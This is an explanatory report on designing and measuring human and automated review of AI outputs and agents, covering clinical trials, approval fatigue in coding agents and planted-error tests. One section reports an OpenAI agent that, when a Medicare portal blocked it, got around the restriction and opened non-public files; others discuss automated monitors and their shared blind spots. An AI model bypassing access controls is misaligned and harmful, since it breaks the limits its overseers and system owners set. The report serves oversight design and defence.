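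Generating a draft saves time for the person who does it, so an organisation can have that person check the draft first and attach the passage that supports each claim. The reviewer can then send back any draft that arrives without sources, and a length limit keeps the remaining drafts manageable. Changes to the review screen can also help. If drafts still arrive faster than people can check them, the organisation has to produce fewer drafts or hire more reviewers, because otherwise the reviewers will keep up by reading less.

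### What incident counts leave out

A list of failures contains only the errors that got past the reviewer and that someone else then noticed. The expected number of reported incidents is roughly:

reported incidents = N · p · (1 − c) · d

N is the number of AI-assisted texts, p and c are again the error rate and the reviewers' catch rate, and d is the chance that an outsider notices and reports an error that got through. Suppose a firm produces 1,000 texts, and 10% contain an error. Its reviewers catch half of these errors and outsiders report a fifth of the rest, so the firm has 10 incidents. The next year it produces 3,000 texts and its reviewers catch three-quarters of the errors. It has 15 incidents, although its reviewers have become much better.

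The recent fall in court cases is just as hard to interpret. Charlotin's count would fall if better models lowered p, if more careful lawyers raised c, or if judges grew tired of writing about fake citations, which would lower d.

The counts also depend on how each source collects cases. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 affected cases from 2026 by searching published judgments, which can't find cases that settled before judgment. Lee's collection includes suspected and disputed incidents, and he warns that an entry does not establish that anyone used AI.

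Errors that reviewers catch rarely become public. Before his audits, Topaz used an AI tool to polish one of his own papers, and the tool inserted a reference that did not exist. The journal queried it before publication, so his audit of published papers could not have included it. Bove knows of the error only because Topaz talked about it. No one knows how many other journals, law firms and hospitals stop such errors every day. A firm with no public incidents may have excellent reviewers or may have been lucky. It can find out by planting errors in its drafts and counting how many its reviewers catch.

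## Designing the review step so that people notice errors

If an organisation plants errors and its reviewers miss most of them, it can tell the reviewers to be more careful or change what they see and do before they approve a draft. The consultant who signs clinic letters probably didn't choose whether her screen shows the patient's notes, or whether it opens the draft before she has had time to form a view. Researchers have tested several such design choices, mostly with language models, though some of the evidence comes from older decision aids that give a prediction or a score instead of text.

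### Judging before or after seeing the AI's answer

People who see an answer before working out their own tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. Earlier studies found this in radiologists who saw software's reading of a scan before making their own. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the effect of this order with a generative system. Seventy American doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with the doctor's. One group saw the model's diagnoses and proposed next steps first. The other group wrote their own answers, pasted them into the system with the case, and then saw the model's.

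Doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 85%, and those who answered first scored 82%. The difference could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. The group that saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which are the parts of the answer that a doctor would act on.

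The researchers had not planted any errors, so this result may make showing the AI's answer straight away look better than it is. The model alone averaged 87%, so a design that led doctors to copy it would have scored well. When the model is wrong, that design could do the most harm. Among doctors who answered first, seeing the model's answer raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%.

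Both groups did better than the 75% that doctors scored before seeing the model's answer. In Goh and colleagues' earlier trial, which used the same cases, access to ordinary GPT-4 barely helped. Everett and colleagues credit their tailored system, but their doctors also had more experience with AI. Only 8% had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

Who answered first also affected the model's answers. Everett and colleagues had told the model to disregard the doctor's answers, but it didn't always. In a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, and 3% of the time when the model went first. A second opinion is of little use if it repeats the first, so a designer can have the model work from the case alone and hide its answer until the doctor has committed to one.

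People can still abandon an answer after committing to it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 online workers difficult reasoning questions from the American law-school admission test. Everyone answered alone before seeing advice from GPT-4o, which the researchers made wrong half the time. When wrong advice differed from their own answer, people who received it without any extra warning switched to it 56% of the time. Only 36% of first answers were right, so many people had little reason to trust their own judgement.

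A consultant is in a better position because she has the notes. The software could have her enter the follow-up tests and changes of medicine before it opens the draft, then mark any entry that the letter leaves out. Neither experiment tested this arrangement, but it would give her a definite list to compare with the draft.

### Showing the source or a verdict

Reviewers also need to find the right part of the source quickly. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, compared three ways of supporting reviewers. They asked 162 members of the public to check 15 AI-generated answers to questions about three articles on threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the answers contained plausible errors that the researchers had asked the model to produce.

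Some participants could open the whole article. Others saw the three paragraphs that a search program rated closest to the answer, and the rest saw a language model's explanation of the answer. The paper reports how often people accepted answers and how often they judged them correctly. If exactly 30% of the answers were wrong, those figures imply the following rates:

| What people saw | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Seconds per answer |
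|---|---|---|---|
| The whole article | 74% | 9% | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 33 |
| A model's explanation | 41% | 2% | 25 |

The times cover only answers that people judged correctly. People who read the model's explanation caught only about half as many errors as the others, but they rejected almost no correct answers, so overall accuracy hardly differed, at 86%, 83% and 81%. They also trusted the AI that had produced the answers more than the others did, even though they rated the explanation no more trustworthy than other participants rated the paragraphs or the article.

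The comparison put the model's explanation at a disadvantage because the researchers had asked the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, while participants read that a different AI would check it. The model sometimes objected to the answer despite this instruction. A model that looks for faults might help more, so the result is best read as a warning about one-sided explanations. The participants were also not experts and had little at stake.

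Paragraphs worked less well for answers that combined several points. For these answers, people with the whole article were clearly more accurate than people with the model's explanation, and possibly more accurate than people with the paragraphs. Part of the reason may be that the search program looked for text similar to the generated answer, which helps people check what the answer says but may miss what it leaves out.

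On the hospital's screen, such a program would find the line in the notes about the blood thinner, because the letter mentions the drug. It would not search for the line about the kidney test, because the letter omits the test. The screen therefore also needs to link each instruction in the notes to the sentence in the letter that covers it, so that an instruction without a link stands out.

### A warning about the case at hand

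Reviewers would check more efficiently if they knew which drafts to doubt. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a screen designed to show them. Seventy-two doctors, all trained in using AI, assessed six written cases and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of the six. A control group saw only the recommendations. The other doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a numerical rating with a coloured light.

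*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that doctors with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The scorers did not know which group a doctor belonged to. The result is encouraging, but the true benefit could be small.

The score covers all six cases and, like the rubric in Goh and colleagues' trial, gives credit for a doctor's reasoning as well as the final diagnosis, so it also doesn't show what share of the planted errors doctors caught. Doctors with the signals may have caught more of those errors or made better use of the sound recommendations. Because they received the accuracy figure and the coloured light together, the trial can't show which signal helped.

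The trial's registration, reproduced on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, describes how the light was to work. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 would each rate their confidence in ChatGPT's recommendation, so GPT-5.1 would be judging advice from its own model. The light would be red if the average rating fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher, and green only if all three models were 100% confident.

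These rules offer little protection against an error that the models share. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 85% (the figures in this example are invented). If two models rate a wrong recommendation at 95% and 90% but the third rates it at 40%, the average is 75% and the light turns red. If the third model also rates it at 90%, the average is about 92% and the light is orange. Many sound recommendations will also be orange, because green requires a rating of 100%, so the doctor has no sign that this one is wrong. If all three models rate the wrong answer at 100%, she gets a green light and may check less carefully than she would with no light at all.

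Averaging can even hide one model's low rating. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 60% average 87%, which is still orange. Showing the lowest rating would reveal the disagreement but also cause more false alarms.

The trial may also overstate the method's benefit because the researchers introduced the errors deliberately. GPT-5.1 might well detect errors inserted into its advice, but it would be more likely to accept its own mistakes. The registration lists the effect of each colour as a secondary outcome, which could show how doctors respond when a wrong recommendation gets an orange or green light.

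### When the AI looks certain

Showing people how confident an AI is affects how much effort they put into a judgment. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked about 1,500 people in the United States to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's probability that each statement was true, which the researchers had adjusted to match how often such statements were true. They could search online, and they earned more for accurate answers. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it gave a 50% chance.

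These participants relied on the AI too little. Whenever it gave a probability below 33% or above 69% that a statement was true, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's overconfidence in their own knowledge. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. Participants' own judgment did help when the AI was unsure. At a probability of 50%, where following the AI is no better than tossing a coin, they were right 62% of the time.

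In a second round, the researchers compared several designs. People who didn't see the AI's assessment of each statement were right 68.9% of the time, and those who saw its exact probability were right 72.3% of the time. A simpler signal with three levels did just as well, at 72.5%. In the best design, at 74.9%, the AI judged the statements it was confident about and left the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's probability for those uncertain statements made almost no difference.

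An organisation could copy this division of work for labelling emails, where one error does about as much harm as another, but it would be a poor model for clinic letters. If an AI assigns 95% confidence to each of 1,000 doses and that confidence is accurate, about 50 doses are wrong and nobody looks at them. A letter also contains many claims, and a single probability doesn't show the consultant which claims to check.

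Although GPT-4o is a generative model, the researchers used it here much like an older predictive aid. They mention an earlier experiment by Dell'Acqua in which people reduced their effort so much that a less precise aid led to better decisions. The fact-checkers also put in less effort, but precise information still improved their accuracy. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best design would still leave some statements to people but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

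### Disclaimers, withheld answers and pauses

Bo and colleagues' experiment with law-school questions compared three cheap changes to GPT-4o's advice. One group saw a standard reminder to verify the information. For another group, the researchers highlighted words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A third group got the argument for an answer but had to work out for themselves which answer it supported. The table covers only cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer:

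| Form of the advice | Wrong advice rejected | Correct advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 44% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 56% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 62% | 48% |
| With the answer left out | 63% | 42% |

Both highlighting and leaving out the answer seem to have made people more reluctant to take any advice, good or bad. Only the disclaimer clearly improved the balance between following good advice and following bad advice, though its apparent effect on following good advice, taken alone, could be due to chance. None of the changes clearly improved people's final accuracy.

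The disclaimer's advantage did not extend to another task, in which the same people estimated how many beans were in a jar. When the researchers left out the last step of the model's calculation, people also ignored more of the good advice, apparently because they were unwilling to do that step themselves. The share who moved at all towards good advice fell from 91% to 67%.

A fixed disclaimer is also likely to lose its effect over time. Participants typically finished the session in under ten minutes, while a consultant would see the same sentence above every letter for years. Bo and colleagues suggest showing a warning only when the risk of error is particularly high, which requires a way to identify those cases.

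Asking reviewers how sure they are would not solve the problem. On the law-school questions, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the advice than when they made the right choice.

A forced pause is another way to interrupt automatic approval. Bo and colleagues cite research on older decision aids in which delays and similar obstacles, known as cognitive forcing, made people engage more with the task. Their own results suggest that extra time alone is not enough. People took much longer when the answer was left out than when they read a disclaimer, but they didn't use the advice any better. If the hospital locks the "approve" button for ten seconds, a consultant may wait without checking anything. If she has to enter the new dose from the notes during the pause, she at least has to look at something that could be wrong.

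### A wrong grade with an AI label

Whether people believe a suggestion came from a person or an AI can also change how they correct it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed teachers in Greece identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which was either too harsh or too lenient. They told some teachers that a person had given the score and others that an AI had. More than 1,300 teachers took part, according to Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*. The researchers measured the "fairness gap", the distance between each teacher's revised mark and an objective rating of the work.

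When the score was too harsh, the fairness gap (the distance between teachers' revised marks and the objective rating) was 22% larger if teachers believed that an AI had given the score. When the score was too lenient, labelling it as human or AI made no distinguishable difference. A school that tested its teachers only with lenient scores would therefore conclude that the label doesn't matter.

Teachers credited the AI with more ability and responsibility when it was harsh, and Goulas and colleagues calculate that this explains over half of the effect. The explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers assigned the labels at random but could not assign teachers' beliefs. The result concerns a label on a score, not the quality of any generated text, so it probably applies to older marking software as much as to generative AI.

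Younger teachers, those with postgraduate degrees and those who felt confident with technology were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. Schools would probably choose many of these teachers to lead their use of AI. Similarly, Beck and colleagues found that data workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

Megalokonomou told Monash University that telling people AI can be wrong isn't enough, and that they need to learn when their own judgement is likely to fail. A school could also change the marking screen so that teachers enter their own mark before they see the AI's. The software could then require a reason whenever a teacher lowers her mark to match the AI's. The experiment didn't test either change.

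### A second reader

If two readers each catch half of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 75%. But an error that one reader finds hard to see is usually hard for the other too. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and each reader catches 90% of them, while the other half are subtle and each reader catches only 10%. Each reader still catches 50% overall, but the pair catches only 59%. If each reader also wrongly flags 5% of sound drafts, the pair could wrongly flag nearly 10%.

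The best second reader therefore has knowledge or information that the first lacks. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study mostly missed the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules, and another worker without that understanding would have added little. For the hospital's letters, a pharmacist could compare the doses with the prescription record while the consultant checks the diagnosis and follow-up.

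A pharmacist who sees that the consultant has already approved a letter may read it less closely, and the consultant may take less care if she knows the pharmacist will read it too. The hospital can hide the consultant's decision until the pharmacist has recorded hers, and it can separately count the errors each of them catches. If the pharmacist almost never finds an error the consultant missed, her time is probably better spent elsewhere.

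### Errors caught and time spent

A design that catches more errors usually takes more time or produces more false alarms. Whether it is worth adopting depends on the change in each:

gain per output = p · Δc · L − (1 − p) · Δf · W − ΔR

As before, p is the share of outputs that are wrong, and L is the loss from an error that gets through. Δc is the rise in the catch rate, Δf is the rise in the false-alarm rate, W is the cost of rejecting a correct output, and ΔR is the added cost of review time.

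In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people given the three paragraphs caught 40 percentage points more of the errors than people given the model's explanation. They also rejected 14 points more of the correct answers and took almost 8 seconds longer per answer. Suppose that 4% of an organisation's outputs are wrong, each needless rejection costs £10, and a reviewer's time costs £60 an hour. The paragraphs then add £1.47 to the cost of reviewing each output, made up of 13p for reading time and £1.34 for false alarms. If each missed error costs £400, they prevent £6.40 of losses per output, so they are well worth using. They cost more than they save if a missed error costs less than about £92.

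In this example, false alarms cost ten times as much as the extra reading, so an organisation that only times its reviewers would miss most of the cost. If 4% of outputs were wrong, people with the model's explanation would make the right decision about 96% of the time, compared with 84% for people with the paragraphs, but they would let through well over half of the errors. An organisation that only measures overall accuracy could therefore choose the wrong design. The calculation assumes that people behave the same when errors are rare as when 30% of answers are wrong. People probably check less when errors are rare, so the organisation should measure these rates on its own material.

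Asking people to judge first takes longer. In Everett and colleagues' trial, among doctors who followed the instructions, those who answered before seeing the AI spent about 92 seconds more per case. If the same were true of clinic letters, a consultant with thirty letters would need another 46 minutes. A hospital that adds this step without allowing time for it can expect hurried entries that no longer help the consultant find errors. It could require the step only for letters that change a medicine or order a test, and show the other letters immediately with the notes alongside.

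## Supervising AI agents that take actions

A consultant can correct a mistake in a drafted letter before the patient sees it, but an AI agent may act on a mistake before she finds it. Suppose the hospital replaces its letter tool with an agent that also books follow-up tests, updates the appointment system and emails patients. The consultant can still check the letter, but she will learn little from it about the bookings and emails.

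An agent completes a task in many small steps, so even a small chance of a mistake at each step adds up over the whole task. If each step is right 99.5% of the time and mistakes are independent, a 100-step task has a 39% chance of including at least one mistake. One mistake can also lead to others. Singapore's official guidance, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (IMDA, 2026), gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure and then orders too much or too little stock in later steps.

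IMDA, a government agency, accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. An organisation therefore has to set most of the limits before the agent starts and save people's attention for the actions that most need it.

### Limiting what an agent can do

The framework distinguishes an agent's action-space, meaning the tools and systems it can use and what it may do with them, from its autonomy, meaning how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal. An organisation can restrict either one. For example, it can give a very capable model permission only to read files. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that autonomy can be a deliberate design decision and need not grow with a model's abilities.

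The first step is to write down what the agent is allowed to do. For the hospital's agent, this might be "book the tests that consultants have ordered for patients at today's clinics". The agent then gets only the access it needs for that task, a principle called least privilege. IMDA adds that users shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. Each agent should also have its own identity, linked to a person or department responsible for it.

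IMDA prefers limits in the software to limits in the agent's instructions. An agent may misinterpret or lose track of an instruction not to open the prescription system, but it can't open the system if its account has no access.

One of the framework's case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation that applies to every step. It lists the employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total payment. The agent never receives salary or bank details, which stay in a separate secure system. That system also blocks and logs any action outside the authorisation.

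### Choosing which actions need approval

IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, and for others that users choose. For software security, *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) also considers how quickly an action must happen and how exposed the agent is to attackers.

Speed and exposure to outside text matter more for agents than for drafting tools. An agent that reads emails from strangers may come across text meant to change what it does, so it needs tighter limits than one that reads only internal notes. The need for speed can justify letting an agent act without approval. If an agent detects an intruder on the hospital's network at 3 a.m., waiting for a manager could do more harm than disconnecting the wrong computer.

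The hospital's rules might look like this:

| Action | What the hospital allows | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read today's clinic notes | No approval needed | The task requires it, and reading alters no record |
| Book a test the consultant ordered | No approval, but a clerk checks a daily sample | The clerk can cancel a wrong booking |
| Email a patient | Only with the consultant's approval | Nobody can make a patient unread an email |
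| Change a prescription | No access | A wrong dose could cause harm before anyone notices |

Dayos, an automation company in the framework's case studies, sorted its internal IT requests in a similar way. It scored each type by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem, but an engineer must approve the fix. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

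Dayos reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees but gives no error rate. It also classes the 60% as fully reversible, which is doubtful for password resets. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, an engineer can change it back, but the impostor may already have read the employee's files.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, and found that 0.8% appeared irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about eight times per 1,000 calls. But Claude, Anthropic's own model, classified the calls, and nearly half of them came from software engineering. An agent that mostly emails patients would have to ask far more often.

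### Why people approve almost everything

The best usage data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic reports these data itself, and it has a commercial interest in customers letting its agents work with fewer interruptions.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests probably concerned safe, routine commands. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, so they were evidently willing to object. A plan comes up less often than a single command and is easier to compare with what the user wants.

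Many people had also reduced the number of permission requests they saw. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

An experiment by Anthropic provides stronger evidence than the approval rate. The company hired 1,053 testers who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it only 13.6% of the time. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

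The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. But the setting alone doesn't easily explain such a low catch rate. The fall over time may be partly because testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to reach 50 requests.

People who must often approve an agent's actions start to do so routinely, because almost every request is safe. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and a developer sees 100 a day, she approves safe commands for about ten working days before a dangerous one appears. The dangerous request looks much like the others, and reading each one properly would take time from her work. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result approval fatigue.

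An organisation can reduce the number of approval requests and still restrict what the agent can do. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, let developers run coding agents in sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what an agent can affect. Some commands then no longer needed approval. However, sandboxes take effort to maintain because someone has to configure each new capability.

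### What the approver needs to see

A request for approval should be short and make the risk clear, according to IMDA. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, adds a plain-language explanation to complex commands. In one example, it explains that a command will copy a database into a dated backup file and leave the original unchanged, which few people could work out quickly from the command itself.

If the agent writes the explanation, though, it can be wrong in the same way as the action, and people given only a model's explanation missed more errors in Irons and colleagues' experiment. The hospital's approval screen should therefore take the important facts from the action itself:

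- the recipient's name and address;
- the full text of the email;
- the consultant's instruction in the notes;
- a statement that nobody can recall the email.

The consultant can then see that a message about Mrs Patel's kidney test is about to go to Mr Patel. A request that read only "Send follow-up email?" would not show her the recipient or the contents.

For longer tasks, IMDA suggests letting people edit the agent's plan before approving it. This takes advantage of the greater attention people seem to pay to plans. Approval should cover only the actions in the plan. If a consultant approves "book tests for today's patients" and the agent starts cancelling appointments, the software should stop it and ask again. For high-risk actions, IMDA also suggests requiring people to give a written reason for their decision, but if they have to do this fifty times a day, they will probably start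 pasting the same sentence.

### Watching and interrupting

A person can let the agent work and interrupt when something looks wrong, instead of approving each step. Experienced Claude Code users tend to do this more. In Anthropic's February study, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

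Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing strategy, from approving every action to monitoring actively. The Decoder is more sceptical, noting that these users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Both readings fit the figures, because the data show how often users interrupted, but not how many harmful actions they stopped or missed. Many of the interruptions were ordinary steering of the work. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

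Supervision also decreases as tasks get more complex. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Agents can also pause to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. This helps when a request is ambiguous, but an agent that has confidently picked the wrong patient is unlikely to ask.

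Whether interruption works depends on how much the agent does before it stops:

actions before the stop = actions per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to stop)

If the hospital's agent sends 20 emails a minute, and a clerk needs three minutes to notice an error and one to stop the agent, 80 patients get the wrong email. A limit of two emails a minute would reduce that to eight. If even one wrong email is unacceptable, someone has to approve each email before the agent sends it.

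Anthropic argues that laws shouldn't require people to approve every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Its data support that position for routine steps in software, where people can test a result before releasing it, but not for an agent that emails diagnoses while someone watches. Anthropic notes that the shift from approving actions to monitoring them may be slower in fields where results are harder to verify.

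### An automated check in place of the approver

In August 2026, Anthropic announced a new default for many Claude Code users, in which an automated check reviews each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

The automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment, while the human testers blocked 13.6%. It stopped 800 commands that the testers had approved. The testers stopped six that it had allowed, so adding their approval would have raised the catch rate by less than one percentage point. However, Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the experiment, and a check could catch every dangerous command by blocking all commands, including safe ones.

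The dangerous commands were also planted, and an automated check may be worse at catching an agent's own mistakes. Ghanem argues that systems with the same training data, developer or base model tend to share blind spots, and proposes a way to measure this:

ρ = miss rate on the agent's own errors / miss rate on independently planted errors

If ρ is 1, the check finds the agent's errors as easily as anyone else's. The automated check missed 11% of the planted commands. If it missed a hypothetical 33% of the dangerous commands that Claude produced unprompted, ρ would be 3, and the experiment would make the check look much safer than it is. Ghanem concedes that nobody has yet measured whether AI systems that build, defend and test software all fail together.

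Anthropic has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users chose their own settings and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the sessions.

Automated checks are probably better than people at reviewing hundreds of routine commands. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Ghanem would also leave people with three responsibilities that a machine can't take over: deciding what the system should do, answering for the result, and stopping it as a last resort.

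### Logs, alerts and a working stop

Anyone supervising an agent needs a log they can read. For the hospital, the log might begin with "31 tests booked, 2 cancelled, 28 emails sent, 3 requests refused", with a link to each action, its time and the name of anyone who approved it. Nobody should be able to delete the record of a failure. The log should record what the agent did as well as its stated reasoning, because IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not be a faithful explanation of its actions.

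No one can read every log entry, so software has to pick out the urgent ones. IMDA recommends setting alerts for events such as attempted unauthorised access or too many repeated tool calls, and deciding in advance how to respond to each. Minor alerts can wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones should halt the agent until a person has reviewed them. If an action needs approval and the supervisor can't be reached, the system should refuse it by default.

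A stop button must halt the agent and any others it started, cancel their queued actions, and block the accounts they use. Stopping halfway can cause problems too, for instance if the agent has cancelled thirty old appointments but booked only ten new ones. Staff therefore need the log to see which steps are complete, and a way to finish the rest by hand. The hospital should rehearse both the stop and the manual work before it relies on the agent.

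It should also put a named person on duty whenever the agent is running, with a deputy. If alerts go to a shared inbox, the IT department and the clinic may each assume that the other is reading them.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. When the portal blocked the agent's request for information, the agent found a way around the restriction. Officials said the portal held aggregated statistics, not individual patients' records.

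The refusal was the clearest moment to step in. A rule that halted the agent whenever a website denied it access would have let a person decide whether it should continue. An alert alone might have come too late, because an agent can try another route before anyone reads it.

Nobody seems to have noticed at the time that an OpenAI agent had accessed an Australian government health portal. OpenAI became aware of the access in August, according to BOL News, and the government's own systems had not detected it either. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the investigation would examine why. An organisation that runs an agent can't count on the owner of another system to notice what the agent does there.

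OpenAI notified Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the access and between 10 and 40 days after learning of it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that the delay drew criticism. The company may have needed some of that time to find out what had happened, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

The notification also went to a general email inbox at Services Australia, which administers the portal and later referred the matter to the government's cyber security centre. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts show delays in Canberra as well.

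OpenAI said its review found no evidence of access to patient records. The review could have missed such access if the company's logs of the agent's actions were incomplete. Australia was still running its own forensic investigation in late September.

The hospital could face a smaller version of the same problem if its agent opened files at a neighbouring clinic. The hospital's escalation plan should name who stops the agent, who preserves the log and who phones the clinic. It should also include a staffed phone number and set a deadline in hours.

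## Measuring how many errors reviewers catch

Organisations usually know how many outputs their reviewers approved, but not how many of those approvals were right. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that guidance on AI in medicine consistently calls for human oversight but rarely specifies how to tell whether it is working. Organisations can test this by planting errors in outputs and counting how many the reviewers catch, provided the errors are realistic.

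### Catch rate, false-alarm rate and d-prime

A reviewer's catch rate (the share of wrong outputs she flags) means little without her false-alarm rate (the share of correct outputs she flags as wrong). Psychologists combine the two into d-prime, a measure of discrimination, which is the ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A reviewer who flags wrong and correct outputs at the same rate has a d-prime of 0. One who catches 84% of errors and wrongly flags 16% of correct outputs has a d-prime of about 2.

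The same two rates show how much suspicion she needs before she flags a draft:

threshold = −½ · [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A reviewer with a high threshold flags few drafts, whether flawed or sound. After management warned the consultant in the earlier example, her catch rate rose from 4 in 10 to 8 in 10, and her false alarms rose from 5 to 30 of 90 sound letters. Her threshold fell from 0.92 to −0.21, but her d-prime changed little, from 1.34 to 1.27.

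The formula fails if a rate is 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) uses a standard correction that replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items behind the rate. A reviewer who flags none of 40 correct drafts therefore gets a false-alarm rate of 1/80, or 1.25%.

### Why an approval rate is weak evidence

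Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and a reviewer rejects 117. She may have caught all 50 errors and rejected 67 correct drafts. A colleague who rejects 117 drafts at random will have the same approval rate but catch only about six errors.

Ghanem suggests comparing how often reviewers override a system with the system's measured error rate, which can expose poor review. If 50 of 1,000 drafts contain errors and the reviewer rejects only 20, at least 30 faulty drafts have got through. Matching rates don't prove that the review is good, because a reviewer who rejected 50 drafts at random would also pass. Ghanem also argues that someone who never overrides a system with a known error rate isn't reviewing at all. That conclusion is only safe if the person has checked enough outputs, since at an error rate of 1% there is about a 60% chance that 50 outputs contain no errors.

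Many organisations can't make the comparison because nobody has measured the system's error rate. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies on using AI to gather and analyse public information. More than 20 named hallucination as a concern, but only one measured how often a complete system of this kind hallucinated.

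Reviewers' confidence is no substitute for measuring how many errors they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced defects without any visible sign of failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of a defect but misread it.

### Planting errors

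Planted errors should resemble the ones the system really makes, so the best source is a collection of faults from earlier testing and monitoring. The hospital could sort them by how much harm they might do and, separately, by how easy they are to notice:

| | Easy to notice | Hard to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Ten times the usual dose | A dose from an old prescription, or a missing kidney test |
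| Little harm | A misspelt street name | A clinic date that is wrong by one day |

A test of reviewers should report a catch rate for each group of errors instead of one average. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), researchers planted errors in scientific papers, from subtle to blatant, and almost every AI reviewer found more of the blatant ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions. Neither study tested people, but human reviewers also struggle with omissions, so a test without omissions would probably overstate how many errors they catch.

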